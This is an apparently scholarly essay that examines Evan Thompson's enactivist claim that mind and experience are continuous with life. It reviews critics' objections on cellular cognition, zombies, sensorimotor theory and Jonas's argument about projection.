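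Critics have mostly attacked the step from sense-making to cognition. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden objected that Thompson's predecessors had confused cognition with adaptation. Thompson replied that every surviving organism is adapted, and that cognition is what the organism does to stay adapted. The philosopher Albert Newen objected that cognition requires an internal representation of a goal, and that a bacterium without one has mechanisms but no norms. Thompson answered that this assumes what Newen needed to prove, because a norm is a relation between the organism and its surroundings and doesn't have to be stored inside the organism.

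These disputes are partly about the word "cognition", which Thompson says he uses broadly. If we accept that usage, he makes a reasonable case that cells have norms and a perspective.

"Valence," in the fourth step, is the only term in the argument that could refer to feeling. Thompson called sense-making an "emotive" process in 2004, but he described valence as attraction and repulsion, approach and escape. In his 2022 paper, he uses "affective valence" for the pleasant or unpleasant quality of feelings. A bacterium that swims away from a poison shows valence in the 2004 sense, but the five steps don't establish whether the poison is unpleasant to it.

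Thompson's argument also raises a problem that he had found in a rival theory. *Mind in Life* opens by criticizing cognitivism, the view that thinking consists of computations in the brain. Because these computations are unconscious, cognitivists face what Ray Jackendoff in 1987 called the "mind–mind problem" of how the mind that computes relates to the mind that has experiences. If bacteria have cognition without experience, Thompson has to explain how the mind that does the sense-making relates to the mind that has experiences. His one advantage is that sense-making is an activity of the whole organism, which in humans is also what feels. That gives him a natural place to look for the connection, though he still has to find it.

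In *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?*, Michael Wheeler (2011) asks how much Thompson's argument depends on self-production. He points out that Thompson counts nervous systems, immune systems and insect colonies as autonomous, although none of them is autopoietic in the strict sense. An ant colony maintains itself as a unit, but it doesn't build a membrane around itself out of molecules. Sense-making requires autonomy and adaptivity, and autopoiesis adds only that the system and its boundary are material. Wheeler imagines organisms whose smallest living units are autonomous without being autopoietic. These organisms would still maintain and regulate themselves, so by Thompson's definitions they would still have cognition.

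Thompson allows that a system can be autonomous without being autopoietic, but observes that every known example depends on autopoietic parts, as a nervous system depends on living cells. He leaves open whether a concerned perspective on the world might require constant chemical self-renewal. Yet his general statement of adaptivity says that *autonomy* is constitutive of it. This supports Wheeler's point and suggests that a network's self-maintenance explains cognition, and that the chemical self-production of cells is one instance of this self-maintenance and sustains the others.

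### Continuity in organization and in experience

Wheeler and others had already argued that life and mind share a pattern of organization, and that mind has a richer version of it. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson added that the continuity between life and mind is phenomenological as well as organizational. He wrote, in a passage that Wheeler quotes, that some of the concepts needed to understand human experience "turn out to be applicable to life itself".

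One of these concepts is Jonas's needful freedom. Another is self-transcendence, or going beyond one's present state. Someone reading a job offer sees it as something to accept or turn down, and is already concerned with a life they don't yet have. Heidegger held that human existence always reaches forward in this way. Thompson, following Jonas, finds a simpler version in metabolism. The third concept is immanent purposiveness, Thompson's term for what Weber and Varela called intrinsic teleology.

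Thompson drew on *The Structure of Behavior* (1942), by the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, for the idea that mind is an enriched form of life. Thompson explains that Merleau-Ponty distinguished physical, living and human forms, each more of an individual than the last. A soap bubble keeps its shape only under certain external conditions. A cell makes its own material and turns its surroundings into a place where it can do better or worse. Human beings live among tools, symbols and other people's actions, and they can change their situation to bring about one that doesn't exist yet. Merleau-Ponty thought of consciousness as a way in which a whole animal is attuned to its world, not as an inner state that comes between a stimulus and a response.

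The shared concepts could show less similarity than they seem to. People say that a metal has memory if it returns to an earlier shape when heated, but the metal doesn't recall anything. Similarly, "self-transcendence" can describe both a person, who reaches beyond the present by being aware of possibilities, and a cell, which does so by replacing its molecules, even if only the person experiences anything.

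In reply to Newen, Thompson says he had shown how certain structures of embodied experience "have their roots" in basic structures of biological life, which is a stronger claim than that the two share a vocabulary. He also denies having claimed that autopoiesis is "essential" for phenomenal consciousness. But showing that experience has its roots in life requires tracing how the structures of experience grew out of those of life, and a similarity between them is only a reason to look for that development.

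In a review of *Mind in Life*, the philosopher Charles Siewert raises a related difficulty about the book's treatment of time. Someone listening to a melody hears each note together with a sense of the notes that have just passed and an expectation of what will follow. Thompson, following Varela, held that the dynamics of brain activity have an analogous structure. Siewert notes that Thompson recognises this might be only a correspondence between two structures. Thompson suggests that an explanation is possible but doesn't argue for it in detail. For a bacterium, a correspondence in structure would also have to show that there is any experience to explain, which is not in doubt for humans.

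Wheeler's main complaint is that the continuity thesis doesn't explain how mind begins. He expects such a thesis to start with living things that have no minds and explain how minds arise as their organization becomes richer. Thompson can't do this, because by his definition living things have cognition from the start. Wheeler concludes that the account obscures the problem and comes close to panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature.

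If the complaint is about cognition, its force depends on whether one accepts Thompson's broad use of the word. If it is about experience, it isn't quite fair, because Thompson thought experience came later than cognition. The preface to *Mind in Life* describes the cell's cognition as an "incipient mind" that "finds sentient expression" in action, perception, emotion and the flow of time. Siewert likewise reads Thompson as treating a simple organism's inwardness as at least a "precursor" of consciousness. A precursor need not itself be conscious, but then sentience begins somewhere between the first cells and human beings, and neither continuity claim explains how.

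### The moving body and the felt body

Thompson's most direct attempt to connect the living body with the lived body is the 2005 paper that he later reworked as a chapter of the book. In it, he describes two kinds of biological selfhood, the first of which is cellular and arises from autopoiesis. The second, sensorimotor selfhood, arises from the way a nervous system connects sense organs and nerve endings to muscles and glands, and so holds a multicellular body together as a single moving thing.

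Thompson holds that a cell and a nervous system each produce their own organization, and that this gives each a point of view. But a cell makes the molecules it consists of, whereas a nervous system generates patterns of activity among cells that the rest of the body keeps alive. The loop between sensing and moving is also older than nervous systems, and Thompson attributes one to a bacterium in a sugar gradient. So if sensorimotor selfhood is something new, the integration of a many-celled body must be what makes it new.

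Thompson turned to Husserl and Merleau-Ponty to describe how such a body feels from within. People see things from where their bodies are, as near or far, within reach or beyond it, but they rarely perceive their bodies as objects while doing so. According to Husserl, the body is present in perception mainly as an implicit sense of being able to move, an "I can" that he contrasted with Descartes's "I think".

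Researchers commonly distinguish the body image (the body as a person perceives it, for example in a mirror) from the body schema (the unconscious processes that organize posture and movement). Thompson, following Zahavi and the philosopher Dorothée Legrand, argues that this distinction leaves out a third, more basic case, which he calls pre-reflective bodily self-awareness. For example, someone who picks up a cup of hot tea feels the heat in their fingers while attending to the cup. This feeling doesn't belong to the body image, because they aren't perceiving their fingers as an object, or to the body schema, because it is conscious.

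When a person touches their left hand with their right, the right hand at first feels the left as a thing with a certain shape and warmth. Then the left hand can start to feel the right. The roles alternate and never quite coincide, so the person experiences their body both as something felt and as something that feels. Thompson concludes from such cases that a scientific account of consciousness has to explain both how the body is directed towards the world and a kind of bodily awareness that doesn't involve picking out one's body as an object.

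Sense-making and the sensorimotor loop help with the first requirement because they explain how a creature can be directed towards things that matter to it. On the second, Thompson admits that the enactive account of selfhood "goes only part way". It leaves out the feeling of being a bodily self and the matching sense of what is other than oneself. In the paper, he takes both from phenomenology's descriptions of experience and doesn't try to derive them from the organization of a cell or a nervous system.

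The paper also contains a reason to expect that no simple derivation would work. Merleau-Ponty observed that a blind man's stick becomes part of his lived body, though it lies outside his skin and his metabolism did not produce it. The boundary an organism makes can therefore differ from the boundary it feels. The sensorimotor loop fits this case better than autopoiesis does, because the man uses the stick to sense and move.

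Thompson cites Legrand's proposal that bodily self-awareness in action depends on a match between a person's intention, the resulting movement and what the person then senses. When someone reaches for a cup, the plan to reach, the motion of the arm, and the sight and feel of the arm moving all have to agree. This might explain why reaching feels different from having someone else lift one's arm. But the proposal assumes a person who already has intentions and sensations, so it doesn't explain why moving feels like anything.

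### Thompson's criticism of O'Regan, Noë and Myin

Kevin O'Regan, Alva Noë and the philosopher Erik Myin thought a theory of sensing and moving could explain why there is any experience at all. They divided the felt character of perception into four features and tried to explain each one.

Two of the features are that a perceived thing forces itself on the perceiver and that perceiving it seems to be happening here and now. They explained both by comparing a book on the table with a book in the next room. Blinking or turning one's head changes the stimulation from the book on the table, and any sudden movement of that book attracts attention. Neither is true of the book next door, which one can only think about. The third feature is that experience is hard to put into words, which they explained by saying that perceiving is a skill and people are generally bad at describing their skills.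 The fourth feature is subjectivity, meaning that an experience belongs to someone and is *for* that person. They explained it by saying that a perceiver devotes all her capacities to the thing she perceives, which makes it her project and therefore something "for her".

Thompson objects that the first three features already involve the fourth, subjectivity. Myin and O'Regan describe an ongoing experience as one that is happening "to me", so nobody can fully explain its ongoing character without also explaining subjectivity. Thompson also argues that their account of subjectivity explains access to objects but not the first-personal character of experience. Suppose a woman is looking at a woolly red carpet. The theory may explain how the carpet's colour becomes available for her to think about and act on, but it doesn't explain how her *seeing* of the colour is present to her as hers.

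They might answer that she is only ready to turn her attention to her seeing, much as Schear would later replace constant self-awareness with a standing capacity for thoughts about oneself. Thompson responds with a dilemma. If being ready doesn't feel like anything, something unconscious has to explain an awareness that seems to be present all along. If it does feel like something, that feeling is itself an awareness without an object, which they were trying to avoid positing. Someone who shares Schear's doubts will reject the first half, because Thompson takes for granted there that the awareness is present all along.

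Thompson's criticism also applies to his own biological account. Sense-making explains what makes sugar food for a bacterium, and the sensorimotor loop explains what makes a cup reachable for an animal. Both explain how things outside the creature become significant to it, but not how its sensing could be present to it as its own. Thompson's concept of autonomy does explain what makes a system a self, whereas O'Regan, Noë and Myin take a perceiver for granted. But this only gives the experience an owner. As Zahavi and Kriegel insist, an experience can belong to a creature that does not feel it as its own.

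Thompson could fairly reply that he never offered autonomy as an explanation of first-personal character. That is why he added pre-reflective bodily self-awareness separately, and why the paper ends by calling for further work on it. Unlike his opponents, he had not claimed to explain why there is experience at all. The criticism shows that the biological part of his position doesn't extend to self-awareness, which he describes but doesn't explain. It doesn't show that his position is inconsistent.

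Even the description of pre-reflective self-awareness leaves some readers unsure what needs explaining. Siewert sees no clear reason why experiencing one's own body should include experiencing one's feelings "as mine", and asks what it means to be aware of something that is not an object of awareness. Until phenomenologists can describe this awareness more precisely, it will be hard to tell whether any biological process explains it.

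### Three reasons for doubting that cells are self-aware

The biologist Lynn Margulis wrote of the "conscious cell", and the phenomenologist Maxine Sheets-Johnstone argued that bacteria have a rudimentary bodily consciousness. In 2004 Thompson asked his audience to consider the idea that cells are conscious before dismissing it. He meant consciousness in the sense of sentience, a feeling of being alive and of making an effort when one moves.

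He nevertheless preferred to think that sense-making doesn't require consciousness. In *Mind in Life* he argued, tentatively, that only animals with nervous systems are sentient. As Thompson summarised the passage in 2022, by which time he no longer found any of it compelling, he had three reasons, which are also the ones he gave in 2004:

1. Being conscious of something seems to involve being able to form intentions about it, as Susan Hurley had argued. There is no reason to think that a bacterium has this kind of access to the things it makes sense of.
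2. Autopoiesis and adaptivity don't seem to be enough for pre-reflective self-awareness, which would appear to need a nervous system to elaborate the body's life processes.
3. A theory of consciousness has to relate consciousness to the unconscious processes that regulate life. This becomes difficult if consciousness is already present in single cells.

The point about unconscious processes concerns how workable a theory is, and it isn't evidence about whether a bacterium feels anything. Most people would say that gut cells digest a meal without feeling anything, and a theorist who gives up this view needs another way to distinguish conscious from unconscious regulation.

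Hurley's condition fits awkwardly with the 2005 paper, in which Thompson argued that access to objects doesn't account for the first-personal character of experience. If he was right, showing that bacteria lack such access doesn't directly show that they lack first-personal experience. The argument also needs the premise that neither occurs without the other. Thompson seemed to accept something like this premise, since he said that even a person who hasn't yet noticed a drill outside the window is in a position to make use of the sound. But he was describing a human listener, and the premise would have to hold for every creature that might feel.

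Thompson's doubt about pre-reflective self-awareness has the widest consequences. If Zahavi is right that every experience involves such awareness, a bacterium without it has no experience, however well it finds food. The doubt then counts against the sufficiency claim at both steps, from life to experience and from experience to self-awareness.

Thompson's reason for doubting that creatures without nervous systems are self-aware is too weak to support the doubt. In the 2004 version, the nervous system provides a "reflexive elaboration and interpretation of life processes". Nervous activity is reflexive in that it feeds back on itself and on the body that sustains it, whereas pre-reflective self-awareness is reflexive in that someone who has an experience is aware of having it. Feedback can't be sufficient for awareness on Thompson's own view, because the swimming bacterium has a feedback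 loop too. He may still have been right that only creatures with nervous systems are self-aware, but to show why, he would have had to explain what about a nervous system's feedback makes an animal aware of its own experience.

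## After Mind in Life: could the same bodily life go on without experience?

A critic could accept everything Thompson wrote about cells, nervous systems and moving bodies and still ask whether it could all happen without experience. Thompson raised this objection himself, using an example from Merleau-Ponty. A soccer player in the middle of a game responds at once to the field's openings and boundary lines, rather than studying the field as an object, and each move changes where the next opening lies. If a body could do all this without experience, the player's experience can't consist in doing it.

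### The zombie argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the objection its best-known form in 1996. He asked readers to imagine a zombie, by which he meant a physical duplicate of a living person that has no experience. The duplicate digests food, dodges traffic and cries out when it burns its hand, and every event in its brain matches an event in the person's brain, but it feels nothing. The argument runs as follows:

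1. People can conceive of a zombie without contradicting themselves.
2. Whatever people can conceive of in this way is logically possible, even if the laws of nature rule it out.
3. So a being could have a person's entire physical structure, functioning and behaviour and still lack experience.
4. So no account of structure, functioning and behaviour can say what experience is.

Adding self-production or adaptivity to the account makes no difference, because the zombie's cells also produce and regulate themselves. The argument allows for a law of nature that links living organization to experience, but Thompson wants a closer connection. He holds that certain ways of engaging with the world *constitute* certain kinds of consciousness, which would make such a law unnecessary.

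### Thompson's argument from sensed movement

Thompson finds the zombie "hardly comprehensible". To imagine one, he says, a philosopher has to assume that a body could behave in exactly the same way without feeling anything. He sees little reason to believe this, and he argues against it with Husserl's analysis of perception. Consider a woman looking at a mug:

1. At any moment she sees only the side facing her. To see it as one side of a mug, she must be implicitly aware that the mug has other sides.
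2. The other sides are the ones that would come into view if she moved in certain ways. Her awareness of them therefore depends on a sense of how she is moving and how she could move.
3. This sense is a feeling of her own eyes, head and hands, which she has without attending to them. It is a form of pre-reflective bodily experience.
4. So perceiving one object through its changing appearances requires pre-reflective bodily experience.
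5. A being with the same perceptual function would have that experience too, so it couldn't be a zombie.

If this argument works, it connects a bodily capacity with self-awareness, because the experience in the third step is an awareness of oneself as moving. Thompson's accounts of sense-making and the sensorimotor loop did not establish that connection.

Thompson says the argument should undermine people's confidence that they can imagine a zombie, and that philosophers who rely on zombies should describe them in enough detail to make the idea intelligible. He doesn't claim to have derived a contradiction from the idea. In answer to the philosopher Albert Newen, he wrote that he strongly doubts zombies are conceivable but hasn't shown that they aren't.

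The demand for detail is fair because the zombie argument starts from what people can conceive, and people can be wrong about that. *Zombie Intuitions* reports experiments in which people's intuitions shifted when the wording changed between "zombie" and "duplicate". It proposes that readers carry over stereotypes about zombies even when the context rules them out. This weakens any appeal to intuition, but it doesn't show that the idea of an unfeeling duplicate is incoherent.

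### Felt movement or information about movement?

Thompson's third step is the most doubtful. The woman has to keep track of her own movements to tell whether the mug has turned or she has walked around it. But keeping track of a movement may not require feeling it. A robot can circle a mug with a camera, use the record of its own motor commands to predict how the image will change, and treat all the views as views of one thing. Nothing in this description requires the robot to feel itself move.

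Degenaar and O'Regan (2015), in *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*, give the simpler example of a missile guidance system whose camera keeps moving. When the target moves, this disturbs the relation between the camera's motion and the changing image, and the system corrects its course. They say the system "senses" its target, though not in a way that implies experience.

Human bodies also use information about movement that nobody feels. The body schema, which organizes posture, is unconscious by definition. Thompson points out that many kinds of normal perception and action require the felt sense of one's limbs and their movements. But a person whose nerves stopped carrying signals about limb position would lose the information as well as the feeling, so their difficulties wouldn't show which one they had needed.

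In his review of the book, Siewert granted Thompson's Husserlian premises but still found zombies conceivable. We can apparently think of beings that move around as we do in response to physical stimulation, even though their surroundings and their own bodies don't look or feel any way to them. To rule out such beings, Thompson would have to show that nobody can form a concept of these capacities for movement without drawing on the experience of using them.

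Siewert developed the point in 2011, when the Journal of Consciousness Studies published ten commentaries on *Mind in Life*. He asked whether Thompson had built bodily experience into his concept of perceptual function. Thompson denied it, but agreed that he had not ruled out splitting perceiving into a felt part and a moving part that are linked only causally. He welcomed Siewert's attempt to rule this out, which starts from the observation that looking and touching are each both a movement and a form of consciousness.

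Siewert's suspicion seems right to me only if one asks what "perceptual function" means.

The phrase could mean keeping track of objects and acting on them. A zombie would do that, but so does the robot, which suggests that felt movement isn't necessary for it. The phrase could also mean that objects *appear* to someone as continuous things. Felt movement may well be necessary for that, but defenders of the zombie argument never said that anything appears to a zombie. Thompson's third step is plausible on the second meaning, but his conclusion needs the first.

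Thompson also conceded that his argument concerns zombies that function as people do and doesn't show that a *physical* duplicate without experience is inconceivable. But a physical duplicate's brain and muscles do everything a person's do. If physical causes alone determined perceptual function, the duplicate would have it too, and the argument would apply to both kinds of zombie. This concession, too, makes most sense if Thompson's notion of function already includes experience.

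Newen cited evidence of unconscious perception, including blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain respond to things they say they can't see. Thompson answered that such patients might have experiences they can't report. He rightly added that they are awake and conscious of other things, so they don't show that perception can occur with no consciousness at all. But if some visual processing can go on without reported experience, he needs to explain why keeping track of one's movements couldn't.

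One could also defend the third step by claiming that, in a living body, the feeling of movement and the relevant bodily activity are the same thing. Michael Kirchhoff and Daniel Hutto hold that consciousness and embodied action are identical and that philosophers must simply posit this. *Crossing the Explanatory Gap by Legwork, not by Fiat* (2016), a commentary on their article, accepts the identity but argues that it can be explained, and sketches how. If the identity holds, zombies are impossible however easily people imagine them, just as water without hydrogen is. But the analysis of the mug doesn't establish the identity. Rupert argues in *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology* that central work in the wider field of embodied cognitive science likewise does not directly explain why physical processes come with experience.

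### Why the argument doesn't reach cells or self-production

Two conclusions can be inferred from the steps of Thompson's argument, though he doesn't draw them himself. The first is that the argument applies only to animals that perceive objects. A bacterium following a sugar gradient doesn't perceive one thing from several sides. In his reply to another commentator, John Protevi, Thompson says that a single-celled organism makes sense of its surroundings but isn't directed towards objects that stay the same through varying appearances. So his argument doesn't count against the possibility of a zombie bacterium, which would have the usual chemistry and the usual runs and tumbles but no feeling. People who think bacteria feel nothing believe that all bacteria are like this.

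The other inference is that the argument, even if it succeeded, would connect experience with perceiving, not with self-production. Metabolism appears in none of its steps. Self-production keeps the woman's eyes and neck muscles working, but the same reasoning would apply to a perceiver assembled in a factory. To connect experience with self-production, Thompson would have to show that only a self-producing system, or one made of self-producing parts, can perceive in this way.

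### Wheeler's question about enrichment

Thompson claimed more broadly that the organization of mind is an "enriched version" of the organization of life. If he could explain the enrichment, he might be able to say at what point experience arises without first refuting the zombie argument. In his commentary, Wheeler asked what gets enriched, and found that the answer depends on whether a system can be autonomous without being autopoietic.

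If autonomy is possible without autopoiesis, cognition requires autonomy and adaptivity, while life requires these plus molecular self-production. Life is then an enriched form of cognition, which reverses Thompson's formula. If autonomy does require autopoiesis, life and cognition have the same requirements, and Wheeler says one might as well call them identical. In both cases, whatever is enriched already has a mind.

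Wheeler sketches an alternative that starts from how genes contribute to development. Genes alone don't determine an organism's form. In Mississippi alligators, for example, nest temperature determines whether an egg produces a male or a female. Wheeler thinks genes can still represent outcomes, just as a computer program specifies a result, though only when a working operating system runs it. He thinks brain states guide action similarly, as when a driver going to San Jose relies partly on memory and partly on road signs. Genes and brains would then share a pattern of organization, although genes have no minds.

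This gives "enriched" the direction Wheeler wants, but it concerns how brains guide action. A zombie's brain would represent the road to San Jose as well as a person's would. Wheeler's criticism of Thompson is therefore stronger than his alternative, at least on the question of experience.

Thompson replied that enrichment comes from within life as it evolves, rather than being added from outside. Sense-making takes more complex forms, and these change the simpler forms they grew out of. Human culture, he says, affects almost every aspect of human metabolism. Mealtimes, for example, shape when people get hungry. So humans have no basic layer of metabolism that stays unchanged beneath the mind.

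He was willing to say that life is mind and mind is life, though he remained unsure whether autonomy requires autopoiesis. He could imagine an autonomous system built directly from a loop of sensing and moving. But such a system would have to produce and maintain its own sensors and effectors, and he found it hard to see how it could do this without something like a metabolism. He also corrected Wheeler's view that autopoiesis adds only a material boundary and a material system to autonomy. The essential feature is the network of molecular reactions. A molecule inside a cell's membrane that takes no part in those reactions is still foreign to the system.

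Wheeler had said that the view came close to panpsychism. Thompson answered that a wave or a soap bubble is an individual of a kind but doesn't engage in sense-making, because it doesn't regulate its exchanges with its surroundings according to norms. He also said he would now word his view differently, so that living is sense-making and cognition is the kind of sense-making directed towards objects. He meant this to clarify his view, not to posit a break in nature, but it moves him towards Wheeler because it allows a living thing to lack cognition in this narrower sense.

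The new wording doesn't explain experience. Thompson conceded to Siewert that he had not shown how to get from life's purposes and norms to subjectivity. In his account of enrichment, evolution transformed sense-making, but he doesn't identify which transformation produced feeling or explain why a creature that had undergone all of them couldn't be a zombie.

### Dennett on agency and reports of experience

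In *Shall we tango?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2011) criticized Thompson from nearly the opposite direction to Wheeler. He found the ideas in Thompson's book "often truly excellent" but not very revolutionary. Much of the exchange concerned genes and natural selection. Wheeler had complained that Thompson attributed cognition to things as simple as cells, whereas Dennett attributed agency to things even simpler. According to Thompson, Dennett cited the motor proteins that carry material around inside a cell, which he called "little porters", and the enzymes that correct errors in copied DNA.

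Thompson objected that, on such a loose standard, planets orbiting the sun would be agents too. He required an agent to produce and maintain its own organization, actively regulate its exchanges with its environment, and generate the norms for those exchanges through its own activity. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions, but a motor protein does not. This is a principled way to distinguish agents from other systems. But a zombie would meet the same conditions, so even if Thompson is right about agency, that does not help explain experience.

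They also disagreed about what people do when they describe their experience. Suppose someone says she is rotating a shape in her mind. Dennett takes her to be expressing a belief, which he counts as a kind of fiction if her brain doesn't process images. Thompson takes her to be describing how the shape looks as she visualizes it, without making any claim about her brain. A zombie would say the same words. If reports are only evidence of what someone believes, a theorist should treat the zombie's report and the woman's the same way, and can ask what the zombie is supposed to lack. Thompson can't dismiss zombies this way because he thinks the woman's words express an experience. He has to explain why that experience couldn't be absent.

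### Degenaar and O'Regan: perceiving without self-production

O'Regan, whose earlier theory Thompson had criticized in 2005, returned to the subject with Jan Degenaar. They agree with Thompson in rejecting zombies, but observe that this leaves open the main question of which bodily processes consciousness requires, and whether self-production is one of them. If an exact duplicate of a person would be conscious, so, presumably, would a duplicate whose toenails didn't grow.

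They distinguish autopoietic enactivism, which they attribute to Thompson, from sensorimotor enactivism, which they favour. The first holds that self-production is part of what conscious perception consists in. The second holds that perceptual capacities and their expression in behaviour are enough. Self-production might still be needed to develop those capacities, just as a scaffold might be needed to build a stone bridge without being part of it.

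On their view, a missile guidance system has one narrow capacity for sensing, while a perceiver can use many in a wide range of situations. To be fully conscious of something, a perceiver must also be able to use what it senses in planning, thought and, for typical human adults, speech. An absent-minded driver perceives the road without being fully conscious of it.

Degenaar and O'Regan treat this account as the default because it appeals to fewer processes, and they ask what it leaves out. They argue against one candidate, autonomy, using Donald Davidson's "swampman", an imaginary duplicate of a person that comes into existence by accident. The swampman has no history of making itself, yet they see no reason why its experiences should be less vivid. This shows at most that experience doesn't depend on *past* self-production. The swampman's cells would be producing themselves from the first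 moment, so an autopoietic enactivist can accept the example.

Another candidate is feeling. To a thirsty person, a glass of water looks like something to drink, and Degenaar and O'Regan suggest that this inclination to act may be part of the perception itself. They admit they have no worked-out theory of such cases. They also limit their account to perceptual consciousness, leaving out emotion, hunger and pain. These are the experiences most closely connected with keeping a body alive, so self-production could matter to them even if it doesn't matter to seeing a colour.

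Degenaar and O'Regan say little about self-awareness. They say they aim to understand the experience of colours, not the experience of being a bodily subject who sees them, and they see no reason to think that one generally requires the other. If Zahavi is right, they can't separate the two so neatly, because every experience of colour is present to someone as theirs. Degenaar and O'Regan mention a proposal that practical knowledge of sensing and moving could provide a first-person point of view without any particular biological material, but they don't defend it.

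Degenaar and O'Regan contrast sensorimotor and autopoietic enactivism by describing two imaginary systems. One is alive but can do little more than guide missiles, and it gets nutrients only when it guides them well. The other walks, talks, responds to people's emotions and writes papers about the mystery of its own consciousness, but it runs on batteries and eventually wears out because it can't produce itself. Degenaar and O'Regan say that sensorimotor enactivists would attribute experience only to the talking machine, and autopoietic enactivists only to the living guidance system.

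Degenaar and O'Regan are wrong about what autopoietic enactivists must say of the living guidance system. By Degenaar and O'Regan's own definition, autopoietic enactivism makes self-production necessary but not sufficient for experience, so its supporters can deny that the system feels anything. The two positions differ only on the talking machine. Degenaar and O'Regan argue that people learn what "conscious" means from what others do and say, without knowing anything about metabolism, and that denying consciousness to such a machine would depart from the word's ordinary use. But people also learned to use the word "water" before anyone knew its chemistry, and the chemistry still turned out to be what makes something water. Degenaar and O'Regan acknowledge that they haven't proved their view.

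In a note, they define the "living dead" as beings that can sense and do everything people can but don't produce themselves. An autopoietic enactivist who thinks such beings are possible must say they have no experience, and so must accept zombies that match people in behaviour but not in physical make-up. But according to Thompson's argument from sensed movement, anything with human perceptual function has experience. If the living dead could have that function, they would have experience, and the necessity claim would be false. Thompson can keep both the argument and the necessity claim only if nothing can perceive as people do without producing itself, and in 2011 he wasn't sure of this.

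## 2010 to 2022: is inwardness found in organisms or read into them?

The zombie debate asked whether a body could do what it does without experience. Thompson also had an argument that starts from the observer, which he took from Jonas, who held that "life can be known only by life". If people can recognise living things only because they know from their own case what being alive is like, then perhaps they are entitled to attribute some inner life to whatever they recognise as living. From 2010 on, critics answered that this meant reading human experience into cells.

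### Jonas's mathematician god

*Projection or encounter?* (Hverven and Netland 2021) describes a thought experiment Jonas used to defend his principle. A god creates the world purely as matter extended in space and knows it only in that way. This god could follow every particle that enters and leaves a bacterium, but would miss "the point of life itself", which for Jonas is that the bacterium is an individual centred on itself. The god would also know the chemistry of the eye without knowing that seeing exists. Jonas thought human beings can grasp what the god misses because they have bodies and know from the inside what it is to be a living individual.

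In *Mind in Life*, Thompson turned this into a transcendental argument, meaning an argument about what has to be in place before something can appear to people as the kind of thing it is. As Thompson restated it in 2022, it runs roughly as follows:

1. To recognise something as a living individual, people have to see it as a single thing that produces itself and makes sense of its surroundings.
2. Physics and chemistry can't supply this way of seeing it. People have it because they live as such unities themselves.
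3. Their experience of living in this way includes feeling. Things feel good or bad to them, and these feelings are changes in an underlying feeling of being alive.
4. So people can't avoid relying on their own feeling of being alive when they try to comprehend life, and this warrants extending feeling to all life.

The conclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest of *Mind in Life*, which tentatively limited sentience to animals with nervous systems. Bogotá (2024), in *Life, sense-making, and subjectivity*, notes that in 2011 Thompson still called the inwardness of simple organisms only "a precursor to subjectivity". On a weaker version, which would fit the book better, people learn from their own lives what it is to be a self with concerns, and can then apply the idea to a cell without supposing that the cell feels anything. But this version gives no reason to conclude that something has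 experience because it is alive.

The claim that physics and chemistry can't pick out a living individual is also doubtful. Maturana and Varela defined autopoiesis using only components, processes and relations of production. A computer program, which isn't alive, could find the closed loops that rebuild themselves in the grid of their 1974 model. Jonas might answer that the programmer had to know which patterns were worth looking for. That may explain why people are interested in such loops, but the loops would meet the definition even if nobody were.

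### The charge of projection

The French philosopher Renaud Barbaras objected in 2010 that Jonas had only a "theory of projection". Jonas had written that an observer makes sense of metabolism by the "interpolation of an internal identity", meaning that the observer adds a self that carries out the visible exchange of matter. Barbaras replied that nothing in the outward process justifies the addition. Jonas had nearly said so himself, since he thought no analysis of the physical record would reveal such a self. If observers don't find this self in the cell, they have presumably taken it from their own experience.

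De Jesus (2015), in *Autopoietic enactivism, phenomenology and the deep continuity between life and mind*, criticized the phenomenological side of enactive theory for its unexamined tendency to model other organisms on human beings. De Jesus took Jonas to be arguing by analogy that because other organisms behave somewhat as I do, and I have purposes and an inner life, they have them too. Philosophers generally regard this as a weak argument even about other people, and a bacterium resembles a person far less than another person does. De Jesus also repeated Kant's point that biologists may have to study organisms as if they had purposes, even if the organisms have none.

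Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward were more concerned about science. In *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science* (2016), they asked enactivists either to give up the "Jonasian inference" from human experience to the experience of all organisms or to find a conception of science that tolerates anthropomorphism. They offered a framework based on Maturana's work as a way to do without the inference. They did not object to phenomenology as the study of human experience, but asked what enactivists gained by trying to teach "lessons about bacterial experience".

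Hverven and Netland reply that Jonas was not opposed to science. He thought that scientists exclude purposes as a rule of method and have never discovered that nature contains none. He also pointed out that anyone who argues against purposes does so in order to convince somebody, which shows that at least human beings have purposes. Since humans evolved from other organisms, it would be strange if purposes had appeared out of nowhere with humans. Villalobos has argued elsewhere, with Ekaterina Abramova, that humans have purposes because they have language. Hverven and Netland doubt that language could explain so large a difference between humans and other organisms.

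These arguments make it more credible that some nonhuman animals have purposes, but they don't show that the first cells did. Flight also has an evolutionary history, but it doesn't go back to bacteria. The arguments also leave out feeling. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, a commentary on the 2016 article, objects that enactivists do try to give a rigorous scientific justification for attributing purposes to organisms. Di Paolo's account of adaptivity is a good example, but it too leaves out feeling, because it concerns only a cell's norms.

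Another commentary, *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT*, argues that the word "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that Villalobos and Ward's position is also open to the charge of anthropomorphism. Even if it is, that would not strengthen Jonas's inference.

### Where a concept comes from and where it applies

Kant distinguished how people come to have a concept from whether they are right to apply it. Suppose that people could understand the heart as a pump only because they had already built pumps. The concept's origin would not determine whether the description is true or a projection. Someone has to examine the heart to find out that it does push blood around the body.

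Critics of Jonas need to do more than point out that people get ideas such as "self" and "purpose" from their own lives, because an idea with a human origin may still fit a bacterium. His defenders also need a further argument, because his principle is about how people form the idea of a living thing. Similarly, the first three steps of Thompson's argument are about how people recognise life, but its conclusion is about which living things feel.

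The inference fails between the third step and the fourth. Thompson may be right that nobody could have formed the idea of a living self without feeling alive, but it doesn't follow that feeling is present wherever the idea applies. A child may learn what balance is by wobbling on a bicycle, and later see that a crane is balanced without supposing that the crane feels unsteady. Thompson would have to show that feeling is part of being a living self, but his argument shows at most that it is part of how human beings find out about living selves.

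### Encounters with living bodies

*Can the Lived Experience of Living Beings Be Approached through Inference?* (2016), another commentary on Villalobos and Ward, finds that neither their inference nor Jonas's solves the problem, and calls for a better description of the basic experience of being alive. Hverven and Netland look for such a description in parts of Jonas's work that enactivists seldom read.

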